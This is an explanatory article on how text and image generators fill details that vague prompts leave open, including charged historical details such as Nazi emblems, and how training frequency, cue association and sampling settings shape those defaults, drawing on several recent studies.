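# How generative models fill vague prompts with charged historical details

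## What a prompt leaves open and how a model settles it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or other media from a written request, called a prompt. The prompt almost always contains far less detail than the output, and the model fills in the rest. When the subject is historical, the added details sometimes include a Nazi symbol, a dictator or a terrorist attack that the prompt did not mention.

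The prompt "a German soldier in the 1940s" fixes a nationality, an occupation and a decade. It leaves open the soldier's branch (infantry, tank crew, medical corps, Waffen-SS) and rank. It also leaves open the year, which matters because a German soldier was probably fighting a war in 1941 but might well have been a prisoner in 1946. The prompt also doesn't specify the insignia, the setting, the pose, the soldier's age and face, the weather, the camera angle, or whether the image looks like a photograph or a painting.

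### Underspecified, ambiguous and vague

A prompt like this is *underspecified*, meaning that what it says is clear but it leaves open details that the model has to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they are going to visit "one of my sisters". Every word is clear, but the listener doesn't know where the speaker is going. An *ambiguous* prompt, by contrast, has words with two or more distinct readings, such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

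Philosophers use *vague* only for words with borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. It also notes a looser everyday sense, in which "vague" just means too general. People who call a prompt vague nearly always mean it in this everyday sense, that the prompt is underspecified.

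In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line between ambiguous and underspecified requests to language models. An ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user is posing, whereas an underspecified request poses a clear problem but lacks information needed to solve it. They add that ambiguity "tends to declare itself", because the wording contains the competing readings. A missing detail leaves no such trace, so a model can fill it in without saying so.

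*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that ambiguity is a property of the language, while underspecification depends on the request and its context. The soldier prompt leaves much less open if it comes halfway through a conversation about letters from a prison camp in 1946. Papers define underspecification differently, though. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts unclear reference as one type, while *LHAW* (2026) reserves the term for tasks that nobody could complete without the missing information. *LHAW*'s definition is too strict for pictures, since a model can draw a good soldier without knowing the rank the user had in mind.

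Text models also often fill gaps without saying so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted the responses of research agents (language models that look things up and write an answer) to underspecified questions by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption, or went ahead without noticing the gap. Going ahead was the most common response for every agent. The guess is often good, which makes the habit harder to spot. When Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model multiple-choice medical cases with some information withheld, it still picked the right option 58 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 per cent when it had all the information.

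Medical questions have one right answer, and a picture of a soldier has a great many acceptable versions. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, offer a definition that fits this case better. They start from the set M of all possible outputs and treat a task as a list of constraints on it. Some constraints are explicit in the prompt (C_exp), and others are implicit, meaning that the user expects them without stating them (C_imp). The acceptable outputs are then

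{ y in M : c(y) = 1 for every constraint c in C_exp or C_imp },

where c(y) = 1 means that output y satisfies constraint c. An output that breaks an implicit constraint is a failure even though nothing in the prompt rules it out. A diner who orders filet mignon and gets it raw has grounds for complaint, while a customer at the butcher's does not, and both used the same words.

If neither kind of constraint applies, the user is indifferent. Wagner and colleagues also allow for users who leave a choice to someone else's judgement and users who discover a preference only when they see the result. Most people who ask for a German soldier are probably indifferent to his hair colour, but fewer are indifferent to a swastika, and some will realise they have a preference only when one appears.

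### Why a picture has to commit

A picture of "a pet" has to show a particular animal, even if the prompt doesn't name one. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) is an early description of this problem in image generators, and it opens with the example prompt "A robot and its pet in a tree". It is a position paper that offers a framework and generated illustrations but no measurements.

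The paper sorts the missing details by where they come from. Some go unmentioned because they are normal, such as the fact that people wear clothes. Others depend on the place, such as what counts as breakfast, what banknotes look like and which side of the car has the steering wheel. An event can also imply an object, as a monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut with. The image itself also requires a style, a lens, a camera angle and a direction for the figure to face. In this scheme, the soldier's uniform is an implied object, and its insignia resemble the banknotes because an institution set their design and the prompt's writer takes it for granted.

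A short prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, even a small one. There are 2^1,500,000 possible colour images of 250 by 250 pixels, and Wagner and colleagues calculate that a text would need about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, to single out one of them. This overstates the practical difficulty, because nearly all of those images are meaningless noise, but a six-word prompt still narrows the possibilities very little.

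Text also forces some choices, though a writer can put off most of those that an image fixes all at once. English can describe a nurse at work without revealing the nurse's gender, but a language with grammatical gender may make that awkward or impossible. A story about the German soldier can leave his collar undescribed, but if it runs to several pages, it will probably name a town, a unit or a commander.

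Hutchinson and colleagues suggest keeping a picture as ambiguous as its prompt by blurring the background, drawing stick figures or turning a person away from the viewer, an approach they label "ambiguity in, ambiguity out". A soldier seen from behind in fog would avoid most questions about insignia, but few people who asked for a German soldier would be happy with that picture. Hutchinson and colleagues also suggest returning a varied set of pictures that covers the possible interpretations, which they expect to be more workable because many verbal ambiguities have no visual counterpart. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of ambiguous prompts for image generators and tries a different remedy, asking the user.

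Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in its training data if nobody intervenes. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "a doctor", which may repeatedly produce a man in a white coat.

### How a generator picks

A generator learns from a very large collection of examples which outputs tend to go with which prompts. This gives it a probability distribution for each prompt, in which some outputs are likely, many are possible and most are nearly impossible. It then samples, drawing one output at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different soldier each time.

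A language model samples text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Once it has placed a soldier outside Stalingrad, it is more likely to add snow and hunger.

Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the stage of the process and the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until a picture remains. The prompt influences the steps, but the starting noise and the learned correlations together determine any details the prompt leaves out.

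Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for where in the network a model settles details that the prompt leaves open. Their examples include "a photo of flowers", which doesn't specify a colour, shape or background, and "USA President", which repeatedly produces images of Donald Trump. They generated images from open prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a separate classifier to label what each image showed. They then tested, layer by layer, how well a simple statistical model could predict that label from the network's internal activity.

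Prediction worked better after the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, than after the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. Adjusting activity in a few of the self-attention layers cut a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087. So these layers affect the choice, and an unstated detail seems to come more from the developing picture than from the prompt.

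A model also settles different details at different points in generation. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) started from one prompt, switched to a more specific one partway through ("a person" became "an old person") and checked whether the change appeared in the final image. Across five generators, time of day, weather, season and colour were fixed early, and age and gender in the middle.

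Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, instead trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the diffusion model's internal activity partway through generation. For details absent from the prompt, layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6 of 28, while clothing, hair and colour became much more readable later. The two studies disagree about colour, but the earlier one measures when a detail can no longer be changed, while this one measures when another model can detect it. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low early score may only mean that the language model missed something.

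Of the categories in the second study, insignia most resemble clothing and fine object identity. If they behave the same way, which is an extrapolation, the scene, light and viewpoint are largely in place before the collar patch takes shape. A grim, wintry wartime scene could then influence the choice of badge.

For most purposes one equation is enough to describe the outcome. Call the particular person, thing, symbol or event that the output ends up showing or naming its *referent*, and write r for one possible referent. Then

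p(output | prompt) = Σ_r p(r | prompt) × p(output | r, prompt).

The equation gives the probability of this output by multiplying each possible referent's probability given the prompt by the output's probability given that referent, then adding up the results. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) has an equation of the same form, with an integral over hidden "concepts" in place of a sum over referents. The sum over referents follows from the rules of probability, so it holds however the network works inside, provided the referents cover all the cases without overlapping. It does not imply that the model lists candidate soldiers and picks one.

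Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model draws the soldier as an ordinary infantryman with probability 0.7, a tank crewman with probability 0.2 and an SS officer with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a clearly visible Nazi emblem appears in 30 per cent of the pictures of infantrymen and tank crewmen, and in 90 per cent of the pictures of SS officers. The overall chance of an emblem is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. A user who generates four pictures independently has about an 83 per cent chance of seeing at least one emblem.

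Removing the SS officer would lower the chance of an emblem per picture only to 30 per cent, because ordinary soldiers wore most of the emblems. The kind of soldier shown and what he wears can each introduce an emblem, and fixing one may hardly affect the other.

*Temperature*, a common setting used mainly in language models, rescales the probabilities before each draw. Values below 1 make the likeliest option even likelier, while values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0.5, three options with probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent would shift to roughly 91, 7 and 2 per cent.

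In diffusion models, *guidance* exaggerates the difference between the noise the network predicts with the prompt and the noise it predicts without it. Strong guidance makes pictures match the prompt more closely and usually reduces variety, so a detail the prompt leaves open may come out the same way more often.

### Charged details

A *charged detail* is a symbol, name, term or event that is tied to extremism, atrocity or persecution and whose presence changes what the output means to its audience. Examples include a swastika on the soldier's tunic and a concentration camp fence behind him, which turns a picture of a soldier into a picture about genocide. His hair colour is not a charged detail. If the user imagined dark hair and the model produced blond, the result is still a picture of a soldier, and the user can accept it or try again.

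The probability of a wrong guess is therefore a poor guide to how much the mistake matters. A model that gets the hair wrong half the time causes little trouble, but if it adds the fence to one picture in fifty, that picture may be shown to a class of ten-year-olds.

Hutchinson and colleagues also argue that a violent image may affect people more than a description of the same scene, and that a harmless request can produce a picture that breaks a taboo, such as the one in some Indigenous Australian societies against showing people who have recently died. They add that a text and an image can each be inoffensive alone but offensive together. For example, a portrait of a Black woman and the phrase "an angry person" are each unobjectionable, but presenting the portrait in response to the phrase reproduces a stereotype.

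A filter that checks the prompt and the image separately would miss that case. It would also have trouble with the soldier, since the same emblem can be appropriate in a history textbook and grotesque on a birthday card. Leaving the emblem out is not always safe either. Some historical details are only typical or optional, but others are required for a truthful picture, and a textbook illustration with every trace of the regime removed would mislead readers.

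## Why the same choice keeps coming back

Ten pictures of "a German soldier in the 1940s" will differ but probably have a lot in common, because some ways of filling in the missing details are much more likely than others. A *default* is the choice a model makes most often when the prompt leaves a detail open. It can be a property, such as the colour of a uniform, or a particular person, such as Donald Trump, whom Zaleska and colleagues kept getting for "USA President".

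A *stereotype* is a default about a social group. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) found that the image generator SDXL drew detectives as men 99.6 per cent of the time and that another generator, FLUX.1-schnell, drew every clock with hands. Both are defaults, but only the first is a stereotype. Many stereotypes that people hold never become a model's default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,705 stereotypes from two older collections into short scenes, and the generator Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in only about a third of them.

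*Memorisation* means reproducing one particular training item. If a model generates ten pictures of soldiers with different faces and settings but the same grey tunic, the tunic is a default. If all ten pictures reproduce the same wartime photograph, down to the scratch on the negative, the model has memorised that photograph. Deleting it from the training data might stop the memorisation but would have little effect on how often the tunic appears, because the model learned the tunic from many pictures.

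### How GRADE measures a default

GRADE is an automatic test of how much a generator varies the details that a prompt leaves open. It has four steps:

1. The researchers pick an everyday concept, such as a cookie, and a language model writes six prompts that mention it without describing it. Three use a familiar setting ("a cookie during Christmas festivities") and three an odd one ("a cookie in a volcano crater"). The generator draws 100 pictures for each prompt.
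2. The language model picks attributes that can vary, turns each into a question ("What is the shape of the cookie?") and lists the plausible answers.
3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, answers the question for every picture. Pictures that fit none of the listed answers, usually because the cookie is missing, drop out.
4. The researchers compute the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

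The score is

Ĥ = −Σ_v p(v) log₂ p(v) / log₂ k,

where p(v) is the share of pictures that show the value v and k is the number of values on the list. A score of 0 means that every picture shows the same value, and 1 means that all the values are equally common.

With two possible values, a 98 to 2 split scores 0.14. An 80 to 20 split scores 0.72, even though Rassin and colleagues start to speak of "default behavior" at 80 per cent. The score also treats an even spread as the ideal, which isn't always what people want. An even spread of ranks in pictures of German soldiers would mean as many generals as privates. Rassin and colleagues list sixteen materials for a bin, including carbon fibre and wicker, so a model that drew half its bins in plastic and half in metal would score only 0.25.

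Rassin and colleagues ran the test on 12 generators from three families (DeepFloyd, Stable Diffusion and FLUX), using 100 concepts, 405 concept-attribute pairs and 720,000 pictures. GPT-4o's answers matched the majority answer of three human annotators on 90.2 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The table's last column gives the share of the 405 pairs in which one value accounted for at least 80 per cent of the pictures from all six prompts.

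| Model | Score over six prompts | Score within one prompt | Pairs with a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.64 | 0.49 | 39% |
| DeepFloyd-L | 0.62 | 0.47 | 39% |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 39% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 40% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 50% |
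| SDXL-LCM | 0.58 | 0.45 | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.48 | 0.36 | 55% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% |

Changing the setting brings some variety, which is why the first column is higher than the second. Even so, between 39 and 56 per cent of the pairs kept a default across all six settings, including volcano craters. All of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of ties showed neckties rather than bow ties. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew bricks stacked 97.4 per cent of the time, and 88.3 per cent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's suitcases had hard shells.

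Most attributes score either high or low, which the averages don't show. FLUX.1-dev, which has the lowest score within a single prompt, varied the colours of cars in a dealership quite well (0.78) but put a pattern on every rug in a palace (0).

Larger models scored lower, with a correlation of −0.7 between size and score. Rassin and colleagues don't treat this as cause and effect, because they tested only 12 models, which differed in design and training data. They also found that higher-scoring models more often failed to draw the requested object, so some of the older models' variety may come from following prompts loosely.

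### What captions leave out

Rassin and colleagues trace much of the repetition to the captions in the training data. People who caption a picture of a yellow banana write "banana", because readers will assume it is yellow. Pictures with such bare captions mostly show the usual version, so a model trained on them learns to produce that version when a prompt gives no details.

To test this, they searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, for captions that named a concept but gave no hint of the attribute in question. They then fed those captions to three models trained on LAION and compared the results with the original pictures. The originals scored 0.64 to 0.65 on the entropy measure, and the generated pictures scored 0.62 to 0.68. The frequencies of individual values also agreed well, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. With prompts from outside LAION, the correlations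 fell to between 0.61 and 0.72.

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link in a different model with known training data. How strongly the training pictures favoured each attribute had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the generated pictures favoured it. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures, but the model drew perched birds unless the prompt specified otherwise.

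If captions of wartime photographs work the same way, few people who caption one "German soldier, 1942" will mention the eagle and swastika on his chest. A model could then learn the emblem as part of what a German soldier looks like. Neither study tested historical subjects, so this is an extrapolation.

The caption test also covered only Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1, which are among the most varied models in the table and were about as varied as their training pictures. Bare captions can therefore explain why round cookies are the most common, but they don't obviously explain why newer models score 0.47. SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL with the same core network, scored 0.52 against SDXL's 0.59, which suggests that something besides the original data narrows the output.

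### From a majority to near-certainty

Which referent a model produces most often depends partly on how often each one appears in the training data and how closely the cue is tied to it. *Sharpening* then makes the most common referent even more common. Suppose a prompt could bring up three referents, with weights of 90, 8 and 2. If the model samples directly from these weights, the first referent appears 90 per cent of the time. If the weights are squared first, they become 8,100, 64 and 4, and its share rises to 99.2 per cent.

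A user who generates 20 pictures has a 12 per cent chance of seeing only the first referent with the original weights and an 85 per cent chance with the squared weights. The third referent drops from one picture in 50 to about one in 2,000. Sharpening therefore makes a charged referent nearly unavoidable if it is the leading one and almost eliminates it if it is the rare one.

A temperature of 0.5 squares a language model's probabilities, then rescales them to sum to 1. Raising the guidance setting in an image generator has a similar effect, though not by an exact formula. When Teotia and colleagues raised one model's guidance from 2 to 7.5, its score for variety under open prompts fell from 0.839 to 0.802, while its score for drawing an attribute named in the prompt rose from 0.261 to 0.315. Developers have good reason to accept that trade-off, since users notice when an image leaves out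 something they asked for.

Tuning after the main training can also narrow the output. Developers often adjust a generator towards pictures that people prefer, or that a *reward model* (a program trained to predict those preferences) scores highly. Reward models give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of one family of tuning methods, repeated tuning makes the output converge on these features. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same narrowing under another standard method and proposes an alternative that preserves more variety. Both works are mainly about the general look and content of pictures, so it is unclear how much such tuning affects the choice of a badge or a person.

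Models don't always narrow their range of answers, at least for text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of language models' answers with a target level and found the answers too repetitive or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Further training on examples moved the variety closer to the target in both cases.

### Newer generators

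Later studies disagree about whether newer image generators are narrower than older ones. Teotia and colleagues found that their two larger models were slightly less varied by default than their two smaller ones. But Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, asked human raters to compare sets of eight pictures from five generators. Two of the newer generators, Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1, beat or matched all the others. The raters judged one named attribute at a time, because people in a pilot did no better than chance when comparing diversity in general. The two studies tested different generators, which may explain the disagreement. Imagen 3 could also come first while still drawing mostly red apples, because a ranking only compares generators with each other.

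Newer image generators still fall back on defaults. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) describes recent flow-based generators, which are closely related to diffusion models, as still converging on similar compositions when the prompt stays the same. Dai and colleagues prompted four generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four drew a white couple. Across the whole benchmark, GPT Image 2's pictures were the most stereotyped, averaging 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, even though 99.6 per cent of them matched their prompts. The benchmark contains only the 1,831 scenes in which Qwen-Image had tended towards one depiction, so it measures how strong defaults are where they exist, not how common they are.

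A model can keep producing a strong default even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Dai and colleagues looked at scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from an open prompt showed the stereotype. When the prompt asked for the stereotype by name, 97 per cent of the pictures showed it. When it asked for the opposite, 54 per cent showed the opposite and 31 per cent still showed the stereotype. Every picture they sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation" showed a man.

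Getting a model to leave something out may be harder still. All the generators Teotia and colleagues tested tended to put blankets on beds even when the prompt said "without blanket". A user who adds "without a swastika" to the soldier prompt could easily get one anyway, though neither study tested this.

### When the model does not recognise the prompt

The defaults described so far start from words the model has learned to draw. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) examines what the commercial generator Midjourney does with words it probably hasn't learned. Its 130 prompts contained invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, Finnish and Tagalog vocabulary, abbreviations and odd strings known to confuse language models. The researchers favoured terms that were rare or missing in a search of 5.8 billion captioned images.

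Midjourney has to return an image, and unrelated prompts often led to nearly the same one. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten recurring images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where a hat would be.

The images resemble each other partly because every run used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. A different seed gave a different default image that shared only some of the motifs. To see whether the effect occurs in ordinary use, the researchers collected short prompts from Midjourney's public chat channels, where seeds are mostly random. They analysed 757,728 images from 189,432 prompts. A program grouped images that looked alike, then discarded any group whose prompts shared a word too often or were too close in meaning.

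This left 4,715 groups containing just under 5 per cent of the images. None of the ten images from the first experiment was among them, but similar themes were, such as portraits and dreamlike cityscapes. That percentage applies only to this filtered set of prompts of up to 25 characters. It may also be too high, because fewer than half the prompts were in English and the model that compared their meanings was built for English, so it could have failed to match prompts that were translations of each other.

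Simonen and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate how well four pictures matched their prompts on a seven-point scale. A full default image averaged 2.4, and a correctly generated picture averaged 4.6. The researchers generated another picture after secretly replacing "raven" in its prompt with a nonsense word, and it averaged 4.9, apparently because the result looked as if a raven could be there. The study used only one picture per condition, so it is weak evidence about default images in general, but it suggests that people overlook a substitution when the result is plausible.

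Historical prompts usually contain words the model recognises. In the same experiments, recognised words dominated the output when they appeared beside unknown ones, and the researchers note that "donald" alone may be enough to produce Donald Trump. The model recognises "German", "soldier" and "1940s", so the soldier's default details probably come mostly from what it has learned about those words, not from a general fallback image.

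### Reading a choice before the picture is finished

In a November 2026 study on using a generator's internal activity to read details that the prompt leaves open, Yamamoto and colleagues trained their language model on about 2.5 million questions and answers about 500,000 pictures made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was about the letter's colour, and the answer was dark green.

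They then asked 3,000 questions about open details in pictures that were new to the language model. It answered more accurately than a slightly larger model that was given a preview of the picture decoded at the same step. Its lead was especially large at step 6 of 28, when the preview was still blurred. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the activity between pictures, so the language model wasn't relying only on what such pictures usually contain.

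They also used the activity to change the picture. They adjusted the generator until the language model's answers moved towards a target such as "pencil sketch". When they allowed only small changes to the image as a whole, this worked 41 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for an earlier method. In another test, they scored 1,375 components of the network and swapped the outputs of the top 32 between two runs. This switched an attribute 86 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for 32 random components.

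The swapping test used pairs of prompts that named the attribute, such as a red door and a blue door, but a model may handle details differently when the prompt leaves them out. Zaleska and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a generator had drawn, say, a man because the prompt specified one or had filled in that detail itself. The classifiers were right 57 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

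The study also provides less evidence about strong defaults than about details that vary. Yamamoto and colleagues told their question-writing program to avoid questions with obvious answers, such as the colour of the sky, so the most predictable choices are largely missing. They tested one generator and trained their language model once for each step.

A developer could use such a reader to check, partway through a run, whether the model is about to give a soldier a swastika armband, and stop the run if so. The warning might come late, though, because clothing is hard to read early on.

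## Training frequency and association with a cue

A model's default depends partly on how often each referent appears in its training data. For example, "USA President" may produce Donald Trump because more of the training pictures show him than any other president. The default also depends on how often each referent appears together with the words in the prompt, which can matter more than how often it appears overall.

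### Why the most frequent referent can lose

A *cue* is a word or phrase in the prompt that can bring up a referent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a referent r given a cue is

p(r | cue) ∝ p(cue | r) × p(r),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The term p(r) is the referent's overall frequency in the training data. The term p(cue | r) is its *association strength* with the cue, meaning the share of its appearances that come with the cue.

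Suppose, with invented numbers, that referent A appears 1,000 times, 1 per cent of them with the cue, and referent B appears 100 times, 30 per cent of them with the cue. The cue therefore appears with A 10 times and with B 30 times. If there are no other candidates, a model that matches these proportions will choose B 75 per cent of the time, even though A is ten times as common.

Overall frequency still matters. If A appeared 10,000 times and the cue still accompanied it 1 per cent of the time, the two would appear together 100 times and B's share would fall to 23 per cent. Sharpening can then exaggerate the lead of whichever appears more often with the cue in the data.

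Most prompts contain several cues, which together can bring up a referent that none would bring up alone. Suppose 10,000 captions describe ordinary plumbers and another 5,000 describe Mario, the plumber in Nintendo's video games, but only 100 of Mario's captions use the word "plumber". That word alone would produce Mario about 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose 10 of the captions about ordinary plumbers mention a video game, and so do 50 of the 100 that call Mario a plumber. Adding "videogame" to the prompt would raise Mario's share to 83 per cent.

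The same thing could happen with "German", "soldier" and "1940s". Pictures with "soldier" in their captions show soldiers from many armies, and most pictures with "German" in their captions have nothing to do with war, but the three words together rule out most alternatives to a Wehrmacht uniform.

### Names with two meanings

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested which meaning language models tend to pick when a name has more than one. They used 49 names that can each mean a company or something else: an animal (Jaguar), a fruit (Apple), a mythical figure (Nike), a person (Boeing), a place (Patagonia) or an abstract noun (Fidelity). They first checked that all six models could describe both meanings of every name.

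To find the preferred reading, the researchers gave a model all the names in one category and asked it to group them "according to what they all have in common". The request favours neither reading, so the grouping shows which one comes up more readily. They tried four wordings and took the majority result. All six models treated the animal and fruit names as animals and fruits, but the person and place names as companies. For mythical figures and abstract nouns, the preferred reading varied by model.

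The researchers then asked for a property that fits the intended meaning, such as the founding year of Apple (the company) or the colour of Apple (the fruit). They checked only whether the answer matched the intended meaning, not whether its facts were right. The table shows the percentage of names for which each model's answer matched.

| Model | Preferred reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
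| Gemma | 87.8 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 63.3 |
| Mixtral | 77.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3 | 87.8 | 85.7 |
| Average | 85.4 | 74.5 |

Naming the type of thing in the prompt ("company Apple") raised the averages to 99.0 and 85.1 per cent, but some preferences remained. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", it replied that Boeing was a corporation.

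To test whether the models preferred the more frequent meaning, Sedova and colleagues estimated each meaning's frequency from nine years of Wikipedia page views. They report a strong link between those views and the models' preferences, but the results for individual names are more mixed. The last column of the next table shows how many of the six models understood the question as being about the person, place, animal or mythical figure.

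| Question | Views, company | Views, other meaning | Models that took the other meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth for Boeing | 10.8 million | 0.7 million | 0 |
| Area for Nokia | 11.4 million | 0.3 million | 0 |
| Gender for Amazon | 38.7 million | 5.1 million | 1 |
| Date of birth for Disney | 20.9 million | 31.7 million | 6 |
| Date of birth for Levi Strauss | 3.7 million | 2.3 million | 6 |
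| Speed for Jaguar | 8.0 million | 11.9 million | 0 |

The first four rows fit the idea that models default to the more popular meaning, but the last two don't. The animal's page has more views than the car maker's, yet no model gave the animal's speed. Association explains this better than popularity, since people often write about the speed of cars.

The question affected how the models interpreted a name more than their preferred reading did. Averaged over all 49 names, the models chose the company 94 per cent of the time when asked for a founding year, but chose the other reading only 67 per cent of the time when asked for the other property. They did better on the company questions even for names shared with animals and fruits, where all the models had preferred the other reading. Hardly anything except an organisation has a founding year, so that cue can overcome a large difference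 in popularity. When asked for the founding year of "Mango", all six models took the name to mean the company, although the fruit's page has more than ten times as many views.

### Popular wrong answers

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied how models answer when a popular option is wrong. They turned 12,210 questions into four-option multiple-choice items, keeping the right answer fixed and varying the popularity of the wrong ones, again measured by page views. They tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The evidence that models systematically favor popular options is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

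In the harshest version, all three wrong answers were more popular than the right one. The correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular answer reached −0.89. Most of this correlation comes from the design, because every wrong answer in this version is a popular one. Random guessing would also produce a strongly negative correlation.

Accuracy is more informative, and it hardly changed. On one set of 874 questions, Llama-3-8B scored 44.9 per cent with randomly chosen wrong answers and 45.5 per cent with popular ones. Gemma-2-9B improved from 29.3 to 33.6 per cent. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name can be easy to rule out when it has little to do with the question. When they put one very popular wrong answer beside two moderately popular ones, the accuracy of four models fell modestly, by three to six points.

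There is a hint of a larger effect in which wrong answers the models chose. In the harshest version, Llama-3-8B answered 54.5 per cent of the questions wrongly and chose one of the two most popular wrong answers 51.7 per cent of the time. About 95 per cent of its errors went to two of the three wrong answers, compared with 67 per cent for random errors. But the same two measures are inconsistent for some commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly chose the right answer 58.7 per cent of the time and one of the two most popular wrong answers 50.5 per cent of the time, which totals more than 100 per cent.

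In another version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one popular name and two obscure ones. The models chose the right answer 11 per cent of the time and the popular name 34 per cent. Abdallah and colleagues read this as popularity overwhelming uncertainty. However, the two obscure names received the other 55 per cent, or about 28 per cent each, so the popular name was only slightly ahead, and the models mostly just chose any name over "None of the above".

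Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, ran a cleaner test that also separates popularity from association. They asked ten language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two mountains is higher. Popular things are often bigger, and writers often describe them that way. Mount Everest, for example, is well known because it is the highest mountain, and its name often appears near "highest". A model could pick Everest because of its popularity, that association or knowledge of the heights.

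To separate these, the researchers recorded four facts about each question:

- whether the right answer was the more popular of the two, judged by page views
- whether it came first in the prompt
- whether its name was closer to words like "longest" than the other name was
- whether the model's own estimates of the two numbers put them in the right order

They then selected questions so that all 16 combinations of these facts were equally common. For each fact, they divided the model's accuracy on questions where the fact held by its accuracy on questions where it didn't. For example, accuracies of 60 and 50 per cent give a ratio of 1.2.

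The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association, so each has some effect of its own. The order of the names had the largest effect of the surface cues and almost doubled one small model's accuracy. Having the right numbers mattered much more in the largest models, where the ratio was around 1.5, than in small ones.

The researchers measured association by the similarity between word vectors rather than by counting how often the words occur together. This measure is indirect, so the true effect could be larger. The questions also named both candidates, whereas a model asked to draw a German soldier has to come up with the candidates itself. Popularity may matter more in that case.

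### Counting names in the training data

All three studies used page views because the real training data is usually secret or hard to search, but the training text of the OLMo-2 language models is public. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of countries, people, films and other things appear in that text. "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times.

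The researchers also asked the models to make comparisons, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. The researchers examined versions of each model saved at different points in training and worked out what best predicted each version's answers.

Early in training, the frequency of the names was usually the best predictor of the model's answers, as it was on 15 of 18 tasks in the first saved version of the largest model. Those 15 included eight of the nine tasks that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model wasn't relying on partial knowledge of the answer. Later, the order of the names became the best predictor, and on some tasks the true values eventually did.

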